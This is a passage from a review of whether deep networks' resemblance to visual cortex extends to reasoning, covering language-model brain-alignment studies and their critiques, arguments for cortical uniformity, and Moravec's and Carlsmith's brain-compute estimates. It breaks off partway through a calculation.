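Several of the abilities that Lake and colleagues described have since appeared in trained networks. Learning to learn is the clearest case, since language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, and meta-learning has enabled convolutional networks to tell whether objects are the same or different. Game-playing programs combine a network's quick evaluation of a position with a search through possible moves. Language models also combine familiar ideas in new ways and answer questions about physical events, causes and other people's beliefs, though researchers disagree about whether they use the kind of internal models Lake and colleagues had in mind. People still learn many things from far less data than these networks need.

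A later list of networks' weaknesses went out of date just as quickly. In December 2022, McClelland wrote in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* that networks struggled to build an argument through several intermediate steps, and that people still had to choose the problems and organise the work. He illustrated what was missing with a puzzle in which the player places two crosses in every row, column and marked region of a grid, with no two crosses touching. People soon work out rules, such as that if a region lies within one column, both of that column's crosses must go in that region. They then set themselves smaller goals, such as finding all the squares where a cross cannot go.

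McClelland argued that networks would need practice in pursuing explicit goals, and perhaps also a counterpart to the frontal and parietal brain areas that coordinate such work. He suspected that carrying out long tasks and constructing multi-step mathematical proofs would require architectures beyond the transformer. AI systems now do both, and today's language models are still transformers.

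## Matches outside sensory cortex

If the brain areas that people use to think work like sensory cortex, the method that succeeded for vision and hearing should also succeed for them. Researchers have found matches between networks and frontal cortex, the areas that process language, and brain activity during puzzles and video games. But most of these matches are weaker than the one with the ventral stream, or rest on less data. Simple features, such as a word's position in its sentence, explain much of the best-known match, which is for language.

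### The language and multiple-demand networks

The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic, inductive reasoning and solving unfamiliar problems. The language network is a different set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers usually locate it in each person by finding where real sentences cause a stronger response than strings of made-up words.

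*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) summarises the imaging evidence that the language network and the multiple-demand network are separate. The language network responds very selectively to language, while the multiple-demand network responds to a wide range of tasks. Blank, Kanwisher and Fedorenko also reported in 2014 that activity rises and falls together within each network, but much less between the two.

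Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. Researchers can test whether logical reasoning requires language by studying patients with aphasia, who have lost much of their language after brain damage. If it did, these patients should have lost their logical reasoning too. Arthur cites a 2026 study by Kean and colleagues which suggests that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language.

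A model that predicts activity in the language network may capture something about how people process sentences but nothing about how they reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models at different points in training with the brain. The match with the language network tracked the models' grasp of formal linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning.

### Networks trained on laboratory tasks

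In early comparisons with frontal cortex, as in the work on vision, researchers trained a network on a task and then compared it with the brain. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys a patch of moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Neurons in prefrontal cortex carried information about both, including the one the monkey did not have to report.

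The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task, giving it the movement, the colour and the cue as input at every moment. The network's overall activity changed over time much as the monkeys' prefrontal activity did. Because the researchers could inspect every weight, they could work out how the network made its choice. Both kinds of evidence entered the network, but the cue changed how it responded to them. The relevant evidence pushed its activity steadily towards one answer, while the effect of the irrelevant evidence faded. This analysis provides a hypothesis about how prefrontal cortex makes the choice, which a high encoding score alone doesn't.

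Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks that involved remembering, comparing and categorising simple stimuli. Groups of units came to specialise in operations that several tasks shared. When the network learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, its units combined tasks in a similar way to recorded prefrontal neurons.

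These studies are the closest counterpart to the visual results of 2014, and they reach an area that supports thought. But the tasks are very narrow. These networks choose between a few responses to a few artificial stimuli, whereas a network that has learned to name objects can handle a huge variety of photographs. No training task is as obvious for thought in general as object naming is for vision, although predicting text has become the leading candidate.

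### Language models and the language network

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word, predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for all of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the recordings. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer architecture might be somewhat brain-like.

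Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found two problems. The first was that earlier studies had shuffled individual samples before dividing them into data for fitting and data for testing, so the regression might be fitted on three sentences of a passage and tested on the fourth. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring samples resemble each other whatever the person is reading. To measure the effect, the researchers built a baseline that represented only which samples were close together in time. With shuffled data, it predicted the fMRI responses to passages better than GPT-2 XL did.

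Holding out whole passages removes this problem, and Feghhi and colleagues did so for the rest of their analysis. They then looked for simple features that could account for the remaining match, using a measure that is roughly

Ω = 1 − (*R*²₍both₎ − *R*²₍simple₎) / *R*²₍model₎

Each *R*² is the share of variance in held-out data that a regression predicts from the simple features, the language model, or both. Suppose the language model predicts 3% of the variance, the simple features 2.5%, and both together 3.1%. The language model then adds only 0.6 percentage points to what the simple features predict, and Ω is 80%.

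| Recordings | Task | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's prediction they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, two experiments with 9 and 6 people | Reading short passages | Sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors | 81% and 90% |
| Electrodes on the brain, 5 people | Reading eight-word sentences | Word position | 82% |
| fMRI, 5 people | Listening to stories | None tested | GPT-2 XL did no better than chance |

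A fixed word vector represents a word with the same numbers wherever it appears, so it carries no information about context. For the passages, sentence length and position accounted for nearly everything that the untrained version of GPT-2 XL predicted. Even an untrained transformer encodes the position of each word, and summing its activity over a sentence reveals the sentence's length. The untrained model's score is therefore no evidence that the architecture processes language as the brain does.

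*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to several dozen models. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over models that also use later words. This undermines another argument that the brain predicts the next word. But models that use context still predicted all three datasets better than fixed word vectors did, and GPT-2 XL now beat the time-only baseline even on the stories.

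Other reanalyses have been more negative. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required a model to pass four tests, including a comparison with controls such as the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 146 combined results passed all four. Repeated recordings from one dataset did pass the test of whether two profiles matched, so the method could detect structure when it was present. But passing every test was a strict requirement, and few independent recordings met all of Jia's criteria, so this is weak evidence that no match exists. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reports that 67 of 432 predictions held up against matched controls in two sets of recordings from inside the skull, but the gains over a simple baseline were indistinguishable from zero when averaged over participants.

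Samuel Nastase, who builds such models, replied to the critics in one of his *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffling was a mistake and that it undermined central results of the 2021 study. But when he spot-checked the papers he knew best, most had held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories, and many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for features such as word rate. He also thought the three datasets were unusually small and artificial. In those datasets, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity disappeared, but another study had found it using fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. Hadidi and colleagues also accept in their published paper that many studies avoid these faults.

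Two more papers support a real match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correlations with fMRI hold under a different similarity measure and appear only for models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match in Mandarin, English and French. Together, these results suggest that language models predict some language-related brain activity. But the critics are right that the 2021 recordings can't support the claims about prediction and architecture.

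### Meaning outside the language network

Some of what language models predict lies outside the language network. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" or "emotion". Each concept appeared in sentences, in pictures and in clouds of related words. For every voxel, the researchers calculated

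*C* = ⅓ (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)

where each *r* is the correlation, across concepts, between the voxel's responses to two of the three formats. A high *C* means that the voxel tends to respond strongly to the same concepts in every format. The 15 models they tested, some trained only on text, predicted activity better where *C* was higher, even in areas that responded weakly to language. This suggests that the models capture something about concepts as well as sentences. But each picture also came with the written word, so some of the consistency may come from reading it.

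The models also capture some kinds of meaning badly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for features of stories that went with brain responses GPT-2 XL failed to predict. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Training the model further on those subjects improved its predictions.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, took this idea further. They made six specialised versions of a language model, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, either by giving the model an instruction or by training it on relevant text. They did this with three base models. From a large database of published fMRI studies, they identified the brain regions that researchers most often associate with each subject. Then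 they ranked the six versions by how well each predicted activity in a region relative to the rest of the brain:

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching version

Displacement is the average rank expected by chance, which is 3.5 with six versions, minus the matching version's average rank. Zero therefore means no specialisation, and 2.5 means the matching version always comes first. Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and statistically significant in 12. Versions specialised in irrelevant things, such as pirate English or vintage typewriters, did not produce a comparable pattern.

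The effect is probably real but tiny. Across all 62 people, the matching version's correlation with activity in its region was only about 0.001 higher than the other versions', and specialisation barely changed prediction of activity across the whole brain. The participants were also only reading or listening, so the study tests how the reasoning areas respond to stories and sentences, and provides little evidence about what they do while a person works through a problem.

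### Completing abstract patterns

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recorded 25 people while they solved problems. In each problem, they saw a row of icons with the last icon missing and chose which of four icons completed it. Every row followed one of eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC or ABCDDCBA, with different icons standing for the letters. Eight language models received the same problems with words in place of icons.

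People were right 83% of the time. The models averaged 41%, but the three largest scored between 75% and 82%. In every model, the middle layers had similar representations for rows with the same pattern, even when the words differed.

The researchers used RSA to compare these representations with EEG, averaging the signal over the 600 milliseconds after each time a person's gaze settled on an icon. They chose each model's layer without looking at the brain data. Over the front of the head, the models' dissimilarities correlated with the people's at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.02 for EEG from a rest period before each problem. To test this result, the researchers tried all 40,320 ways of reassigning the eight patterns in the human data, and only about 1% gave a match as good as the real one.

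This is some of the most direct evidence of a match during reasoning, but it rests on only eight patterns, which make 28 pairs. The patterns also differ in how many distinct icons they contain and how these repeat, so both people and models may be responding partly to visual complexity. The EEG was also related to how long people looked at the icons. Scalp electrodes cannot show that the signal came from the multiple-demand network, and the match was positive over all five regions of the head, including the back. Pinier and colleagues say that the result does not establish a shared way of reasoning. The two most accurate models were not the ones that best matched the EEG.

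### Playing video games

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used fMRI from 32 people who each played six simple video games, which require action as well as thought. The researchers gave frames from each person's own gameplay to two models that handle pictures and text, and to two related models further trained to operate computer interfaces. They instructed the models in writing either to analyse the situation step by step or to choose the next move. For comparison, they used a reinforcement-learning agent and one that builds explicit theories of a game's rules.

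| Model | Average correlation across the cortex |
|---|---|
| Picture-and-text model with instructions | 0.047 |
| Action model with instructions | 0.045 |
| Picture-and-text model without instructions | 0.029 |
| Action model without instructions | 0.027 |
| Theory-building agent | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 0.005 |

The newer models did better than both agents, even when reduced to eight features, the same number used to describe the theory-building agent. Instructions helped about twice as much in frontal, parietal and movement-planning areas as in early visual cortex. Scrambled text and instructions to describe only colours helped much less, so the benefit depended on what the instructions asked for.

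These correlations are very low, though. A correlation of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variance. Noise in the scans must be part of the reason, but Oota and colleagues did not correct these figures for it. The frames also reflect what the player had just done, and the models' features could be used to guess the player's key presses better than chance. Some of the match in frontal and movement areas may therefore come from movement and not from planning.

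### Thinking effort

Another approach compares how much work a problem takes for people and for models. Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues reported in 2025 that these chains were longer on problems that took people more time, across seven kinds of task. The study compared behaviour and used no brain recordings.

Arthur's experiment extended the finding to abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for something. In an online test, 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Longer stories take more time to read, so Arthur statistically removed the effect of length. The remaining correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The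 best model accounted for 35% of the variance that any model could explain. People were also more accurate on stories that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right (82.5%) than on those it got wrong (47.8%).

*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning measures effort. Vankov and colleagues made the model gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, for less time or not at all on six of de Varda's tasks. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model's reasoning was also about as long for one-digit addition as for two-digit addition, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more about hard problems because their training examples did.

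Their objection is serious for Arthur's result too, since gpt-oss-120b was also the model that best matched people's response times on the stories. Arthur chose abduction partly because a story has no formal structure that reveals its difficulty. Arthur also found that more reasoning made answers more accurate on the hardest third of the stories, so at least some of the extra text seems to be useful. But a model might still have learned to write more about confusing stories even when it doesn't need to. There is fairly good evidence that similar problems are difficult for people and models, but the cause of this similarity remains unclear.

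### Why these matches are harder to interpret

Laboratories studying the ventral stream could show the same pictures of objects and compare scores, but research on language and reasoning has no agreed set of stimuli. *SIGNAL*, which presents a more controlled set of sentences, notes that most earlier studies used news or stories. Each of the reasoning experiments above used its own puzzle or game. *Linguistics and human brain* adds that studies of language rely mostly on passive reading and listening. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) is an exception, analysing scans of seven people in conversation. Language models predicted brain activity both while people spoke and while they listened, and did better when given more of the preceding dialogue.

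Anatomy is also less helpful here. Researchers knew the order of the areas in the ventral stream before they compared it with the layers of a network. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that the stages of language processing are not understood well enough for a similar check. In reasoning, the order of the stages may differ between problems.

People may also differ in how they solve a problem. Almost everyone recognises a car in much the same way, but one person may solve ABCDDCBA by noticing its symmetry and another by working through it letter by letter. In the pattern experiment, each person's frontal EEG correlated with the average of the others at only 0.24. The models' correlation with individuals was 0.19, far below the 0.61 they reached with the group average. Averaging removes differences in strategy as well as noise, so the result may not describe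 how any one person solved the problem.

Timing is also a problem. A picture causes a burst of activity in IT about 100 milliseconds later, so researchers know when to look. Thinking takes seconds, its pace varies, and much of the activity depends on what the person was thinking a moment earlier. Slow activity of this kind allowed a baseline containing no language to outperform GPT-2 XL. The noise ceiling is also hard to estimate, because that requires repeating the stimulus, and someone who has already solved a puzzle may remember the answer.

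## Arguments that extend the sensory result to the whole brain

Direct comparisons have not established that thought works the way perception does, so people who believe that it does often rely on two indirect arguments. The argument from cortical uniformity is that all of neocortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, so whatever explains vision also explains planning. The argument from computing power takes the number of operations a network needs to match the retina or visual cortex and scales it up to the whole brain.

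### Mountcastle's hypothesis

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed cortical uniformity, the idea that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Jeff Hawkins popularised it in his book *On Intelligence*, and the online essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his summary. Mountcastle inferred the common operation from anatomy. According to the summary, areas that process sound have the same layers, cell types and connections as areas that process touch, control muscles or handle language, and the remaining differences are so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. On Mountcastle's account, genes determine how areas connect to each other and to the rest of the nervous system, and those connections make one area visual and another motor.

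Later writers added evidence from surgery, from blind people and from AI. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neocortex looks much the same everywhere, which suggests that it does much the same thing everywhere.
2. An area that receives another sense's input learns to process it.
3. People can use a cortical area for tasks it did not evolve to do.
4. So neocortex runs one general learning algorithm.
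5. Deep learning is an algorithm of the same kind, so it can learn whatever neocortex can learn.

*Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) argues that cortical areas are similar enough to suggest one template, repeated many times with modifications, even though they differ in layer thickness, the density of particular cells and local connections. It also cites experiments on learning in several domains. In each, people divided a stream of input into chunks where the next item was hardest to predict, then used the chunks as parts of larger patterns. This is evidence that people learn different things in similar ways, but it doesn't show that every cortical area does the learning.

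Inferring function from appearance is risky. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502, an early microprocessor with about 3,510 transistors. Some transistors did generic work that only the game *Donkey Kong* needed, so disabling any one of them stopped that game but not another, which made them look specialised for it. Even with a complete map of the chip's wiring, the methods never identified its functional parts, such as the arithmetic unit and the instruction decoder. These parts do very different jobs although they are all made of transistors, and areas of cortex with similar cells could also do different jobs.

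### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments on uniformity gave auditory cortex input from the eyes. Sound signals normally reach auditory cortex through the medial geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, surgeons operated on newborn animals, damaging the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the retina normally end, and cutting the auditory fibres that enter the medial geniculate nucleus. Fibres from the retina then grew into that nucleus. Sur's laboratory did this in ferrets, while Frost directed retinal fibres to the thalamic relay for touch in hamsters. The surgeons did not alter the connections from thalamus to cortex.

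*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reviews the ferret results. In the adult animals, patches of primary auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, and the patches formed a map like the one in V1. The sideways connections within the area also came to resemble those of V1 more than those of normal auditory cortex.

A later experiment tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets detected lights well on the side that the rewired pathway served, even after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relays in the thalamus. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex sharply reduced their detection of lights but not of sounds, so they must have been using that cortex to see the lights.

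However, the ferrets only had to notice a light and distinguish it from a sound, which they could do without using the map of edges in that cortex. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) adds that the animals' vision had defects, that their auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and that its anatomy changed only partly.

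The experimenters themselves suggested only that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". This supports uniformity within primary sensory cortex, where deep networks already match the brain best, but the argument about general intelligence needs evidence from frontal cortex. In 2014 Marcus and colleagues knew of no published experiment that had successfully sent visual input to prefrontal cortex, and Makin and Krakauer still treated the likely result as an open question in 2023. Such an experiment might fail even if the cortex were uniform, because the growing fibres in the ferrets partly followed molecular cues that visual and auditory areas share.

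### Braille, echolocation and missing brain tissue

Many blind people read Braille at more than seven characters a second, and some navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex during both tasks. Defenders of uniformity argue that visual cortex cannot have evolved to read raised dots, so it must have a general ability to learn.

Activity alone does not show that the area contributes to the task. Researchers have tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS, which disrupts a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille. But pulses over the brain area for the reading hand disrupted reading less, which is odd if visual cortex was simply helping to process touch.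 Another study found that TMS over V1 impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the pulses in the Braille experiment may have affected language. TMS can also affect areas some distance from its target.

Makin and Krakauer argue that the visual cortex of blind people has not acquired a new function. They think that everyone has weak connections to it from touch and hearing, and that these become stronger when input from the eyes is missing. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that sighted adults who learned Braille by touch showed increased activity in visual cortex, including an area that normally responds to written words. TMS over that area made their reading less accurate. The paper interprets this as large-scale reorganisation, but the area was still helping people to read words, so it may have continued its usual function with input from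 the fingers instead of the eyes.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* also cites a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five, later graduated from college and had above-average intelligence. According to the essay, the right half took over the work of the left. Makin and Krakauer give a simpler explanation for recoveries of this kind. Language usually activates both halves of the brain, though the left more strongly, so an intact right half can build on the language processing it already does. If any part of a young cortex could take over from any other, children who have strokes around birth should generally recover well, but most are left with lifelong disabilities.

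These cases are good evidence that a cortical area can adapt to input from a different source, but weaker evidence that it can learn a wholly different kind of computation. Extending the argument from recognising objects to planning requires the second kind of flexibility.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) proposes that the brain learns nearly all of its important abilities. On his view, the only innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with the view of evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem.

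One of his reasons is that the genome is small. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that it holds about 10¹⁰ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. That is one bit for every 10,000 synapses, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. But they could still specify different rules for many specialised areas. If cortex had 200 areas and each needed a million bits of instructions, the instructions would take up 2% of the genome.

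Cannell's main reason for extending the argument to AI was the success of deep learning. By 2015, networks trained by gradient descent led the field in recognising images and speech and had learned to play Atari games, and some had representations like those in cortex. He concluded that simple architectures combined with universal learning were a path to general intelligence, and perhaps the only viable one.

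The essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* states the inference more carefully. It describes surprise that one general method succeeded at seeing, speaking and judging a Go position, which had seemed to require very different mechanisms. Deep learning showed that general learning algorithms exist, which makes it more plausible that evolution found one, though cortex need not work as artificial networks do.

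Go is a helpful case because judging a position goes beyond perception. The program AlphaGo Zero combined a network's immediate judgement of the board with a search through possible moves. Without the search, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that had beaten the European champion. With the search, the rating was 5,185. Elo ratings convert into expected scores:

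expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the number of rating points by which a player trails an opponent. The network alone trailed the full program by 2,130 points, which gives it an expected score of about one point in 200,000 games. Gradient descent had produced something like a strong player's intuition, but planning made the program far stronger, and in this program engineers had supplied the planning procedure.

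Cannell also claims that many learning algorithms, given suitable sensory data, develop features like those of cortex, and treats this as proof that cortex uses a single algorithm. This is closer to a reason for doubt, because if many algorithms produce the same features, those features can't show which one the brain uses. Similar alignment scores from many networks likewise don't show which model is right. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues also concluded that brains and networks probably learn by different mechanisms.

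### Buckner and abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a version of the argument that does not require a uniform cortex. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume held that people derive general ideas from particular experiences, but they could not explain how. For example, someone who has seen only particular triangles, each with its own angles and size, forms an idea that applies to all triangles. In 2018 Buckner argued that deep convolutional networks show how this could work, through a process he calls transformational abstraction. Each layer converts its input into a form that depends less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or orientation, until very different examples have similar representations.

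In a later book, Buckner extends the idea to other faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention. He treats them as separate modules with different structures that all learn by general methods and use abstractions that begin in perception. Imagining a triangle, for example, could reverse the process of abstraction by turning a general representation into a particular picture. On this view, a machine would need several cooperating networks rather than one larger vision network.

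Experiments by Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues give this view some support, because earlier training on pictures helped networks with the more logical task of judging whether two shapes are the same. But abstraction also discards information, and the right information to discard depends on the purpose. A network that names chess pieces can ignore small differences in a piece's position, but a player needs to know which square it occupies. Buckner's account relies on other faculties, such as imagination, to work out what would follow from a move. Its success therefore depends on whether general learning methods can produce those faculties too, which the match with sensory cortex cannot establish.

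### Measured differences between cortical areas

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, rejects the idea of a single cortical operation. Marcus and colleagues point out that, after about forty years, its supporters had not agreed on what the operation was. They also list measured differences between cortical areas that look alike under a microscope.

| Feature | Primary sensory cortex | Frontal or motor cortex |
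|---|---|---|
| Spines, the small bumps where a neuron receives input | Relatively few per neuron in V1 | Up to 23 times as many per neuron in prefrontal cortex |
| Commonest of three types of inhibitory neuron | In V1, cells containing parvalbumin (about 75%) | In prefrontal cortex, cells containing calretinin (about 45%) |
| Main local connections | From layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, and from layer 5 to layer 2 | In motor cortex, from layer 2 to layer 5 |
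| Chance that nearby neurons connect recurrently | Lower | Substantially higher in frontal cortex |
| Short-term effect of repeated signals on excitatory synapses | Usually weakens them | Strengthens some of them in frontal cortex |

Some of these differences suit what each area does. Working memory requires neurons to stay active after a stimulus has gone, and recurrent connections and strengthening synapses both help them do so. Marcus and colleagues propose that cortex contains a varied set of building blocks. Sensory areas would be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, while prefrontal areas would have circuits for storing items, putting them in order and binding variables. Binding a variable means temporarily attaching a value to a placeholder, as in letting *x* equal 7 or identifying the subject of a sentence. Marcus and colleagues present their list of building blocks as a preliminary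 guess.

Seol, an independent researcher, makes a similar argument using a century of maps of cortical cells. He points to the dense layer 4 in V1 and the thick layers 5 and 6 in an area that processes motion, and argues that AI, like the cortex, should combine different architectures. But he concedes that a boundary between two kinds of tissue does not show what either computes. His paper adds little to the measurements that Marcus and colleagues had already collected.

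These measurements are strong evidence against the claim that every area performs the same operation, but weaker evidence against the claim that every area learns by the same rule. Convolutional networks and transformers process their input quite differently, yet engineers train both by gradient descent. Cortex could likewise apply one learning rule to many kinds of circuit. That would still help the argument for general intelligence, but engineers could not rely on vision networks for the right architecture and would have to find circuits suited to memory and planning as well.

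### Developmental triggers

Another possible explanation for the flexibility of cortex is that cortical areas contain several inherited programs, and the type of input determines which one becomes active. Visual signals would trigger a program for vision wherever they arrived. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares this to the development of stem cells, which start out alike and become skin or muscle in response to chemical signals, even though skin and muscle do different jobs.

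The ferret experiments cannot distinguish between a general learning algorithm and a dedicated visual program triggered by visual input. Ferrets evolved to see, so either one would produce a map of edges in auditory cortex. A better test uses input that evolution could not have prepared the brain for. Some blind people have learned a basic form of vision from a device that turns camera images into patterns on the tongue. Human echolocation and skill at Go are also hard to explain by a dedicated program.

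The trigger hypothesis can account for these cases if people combine several inherited abilities, such as judging shapes by touch and locating sounds in space. The essay argues that one general algorithm is the simpler explanation, especially since deep learning has shown that such algorithms work. But the brain evolved by adding to and modifying earlier parts, so simplicity is not a reliable guide to how it works. A mixed account fits the evidence best, in which flexible learning takes place within an inherited layout that makes some areas much better suited to certain jobs.

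### Planning and motivation outside the cortex

Even a perfectly uniform cortex would not be a complete mind. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, Sejnowski (2020) is sympathetic to much of the uniformity argument and describes the neocortex as a general-purpose learning architecture that is similar throughout, though with specialised regions. But he adds that the neocortex works with many special-purpose structures beneath it, and that controlling movement and staying alive require a much wider range of architectures.

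Motivation depends partly on dopamine neurons in the brainstem, which send signals to cortex and to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that learn from reward. The neurons signal how far events differ from what the animal expected. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding quantity is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward the animal has just received, *V*(*s*) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, and *V*(*s*′) is what it expects in its new one. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If an animal expected a reward of 5, receives 8 and expects nothing further, *δ* is 3, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. An image classifier's loss measures only whether a label is right, so the classifier doesn't learn which outcomes are worth pursuing.

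Other structures contribute too. The cerebellum predicts the sensory results of movements. Marcus and colleagues describe a theory in which the basal ganglia control what prefrontal cortex stores in working memory. On that theory, even binding a variable requires cortex and the basal ganglia to work together.

This is a bigger problem for the inference from sensory cortex to the whole brain than for the prospects of AI. Engineers can build reward learning into a machine, and Sejnowski notes that it helped AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player in 2017. Cannell also gives the basal ganglia a central role, comparing them to a computer's processor. But an argument that includes the basal ganglia rests on a larger design. The networks that match visual cortex are only one component of that design, and the match provides no evidence about the others.

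### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The argument from computing power starts with the number of operations a machine needs to do the work of one part of the visual system. Engineers can scale that number up, based on the part's share of the brain, to estimate how many operations the whole brain's work requires. They don't need to know how cortex works to do this. Carlsmith (2020) calls this the functional method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

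Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain. He assumed that each cell reports whether there is an edge or a movement in a small patch of the view. In his experience with robots, detecting one took about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second because people cannot distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that:

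10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain has 75,000 times the mass of the retina and rounded this up to 100,000. He multiplied that by his estimate for the retina, 10⁹ calculations per second, to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Both parts of the calculation are open to dispute. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Later researchers trained networks to predict the electrical spikes of ganglion cells. Carlsmith estimates that such a network would need about 10⁷ operations per second for each cell if it is convolutional and about 10⁸ if it is recurrent. For a million cells, that is 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

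The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain exceeds the retina by different amounts depending on what one counts. Carlsmith's estimates for the whole brain, in operations per second, are:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's figure | From the convolutional network | From the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
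| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest. Carlsmith suspects that the newer networks use far more operations than the retina's task requires, because their designers were trying to predict spikes and had little reason to limit computation. Some image classifiers process larger images with about as many operations as these networks use.

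### Scaling up from visual cortex

The retina's functions are fairly well understood, but it changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and has fewer recurrent connections. Visual cortex is more representative, but researchers know much less about what it does, so they can't say how much of its function a network reproduces.

Carlsmith's calculation for visual cortex can be written as

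*B* = (*N* × *h*) / (*s* × *f*)

*B* is the estimate for the whole brain, and *N* is the number of operations per second the network uses. *h* is how many times more operations per second it would need to recognise objects as well as people do. *s* is the share of the brain's neurons in visual cortex, and *f* is the fraction of visual cortex's capacity used for the network's task.

Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that includes the right category among its five guesses for about 95% of ImageNet pictures. It takes about 10⁹ operations to process a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so *N* is 10¹⁰. He guesses that visual cortex contains between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. Suppose the share is 10%, that classifying pictures takes up 1% of the area's capacity, and that matching people would take 100 times as many operations:

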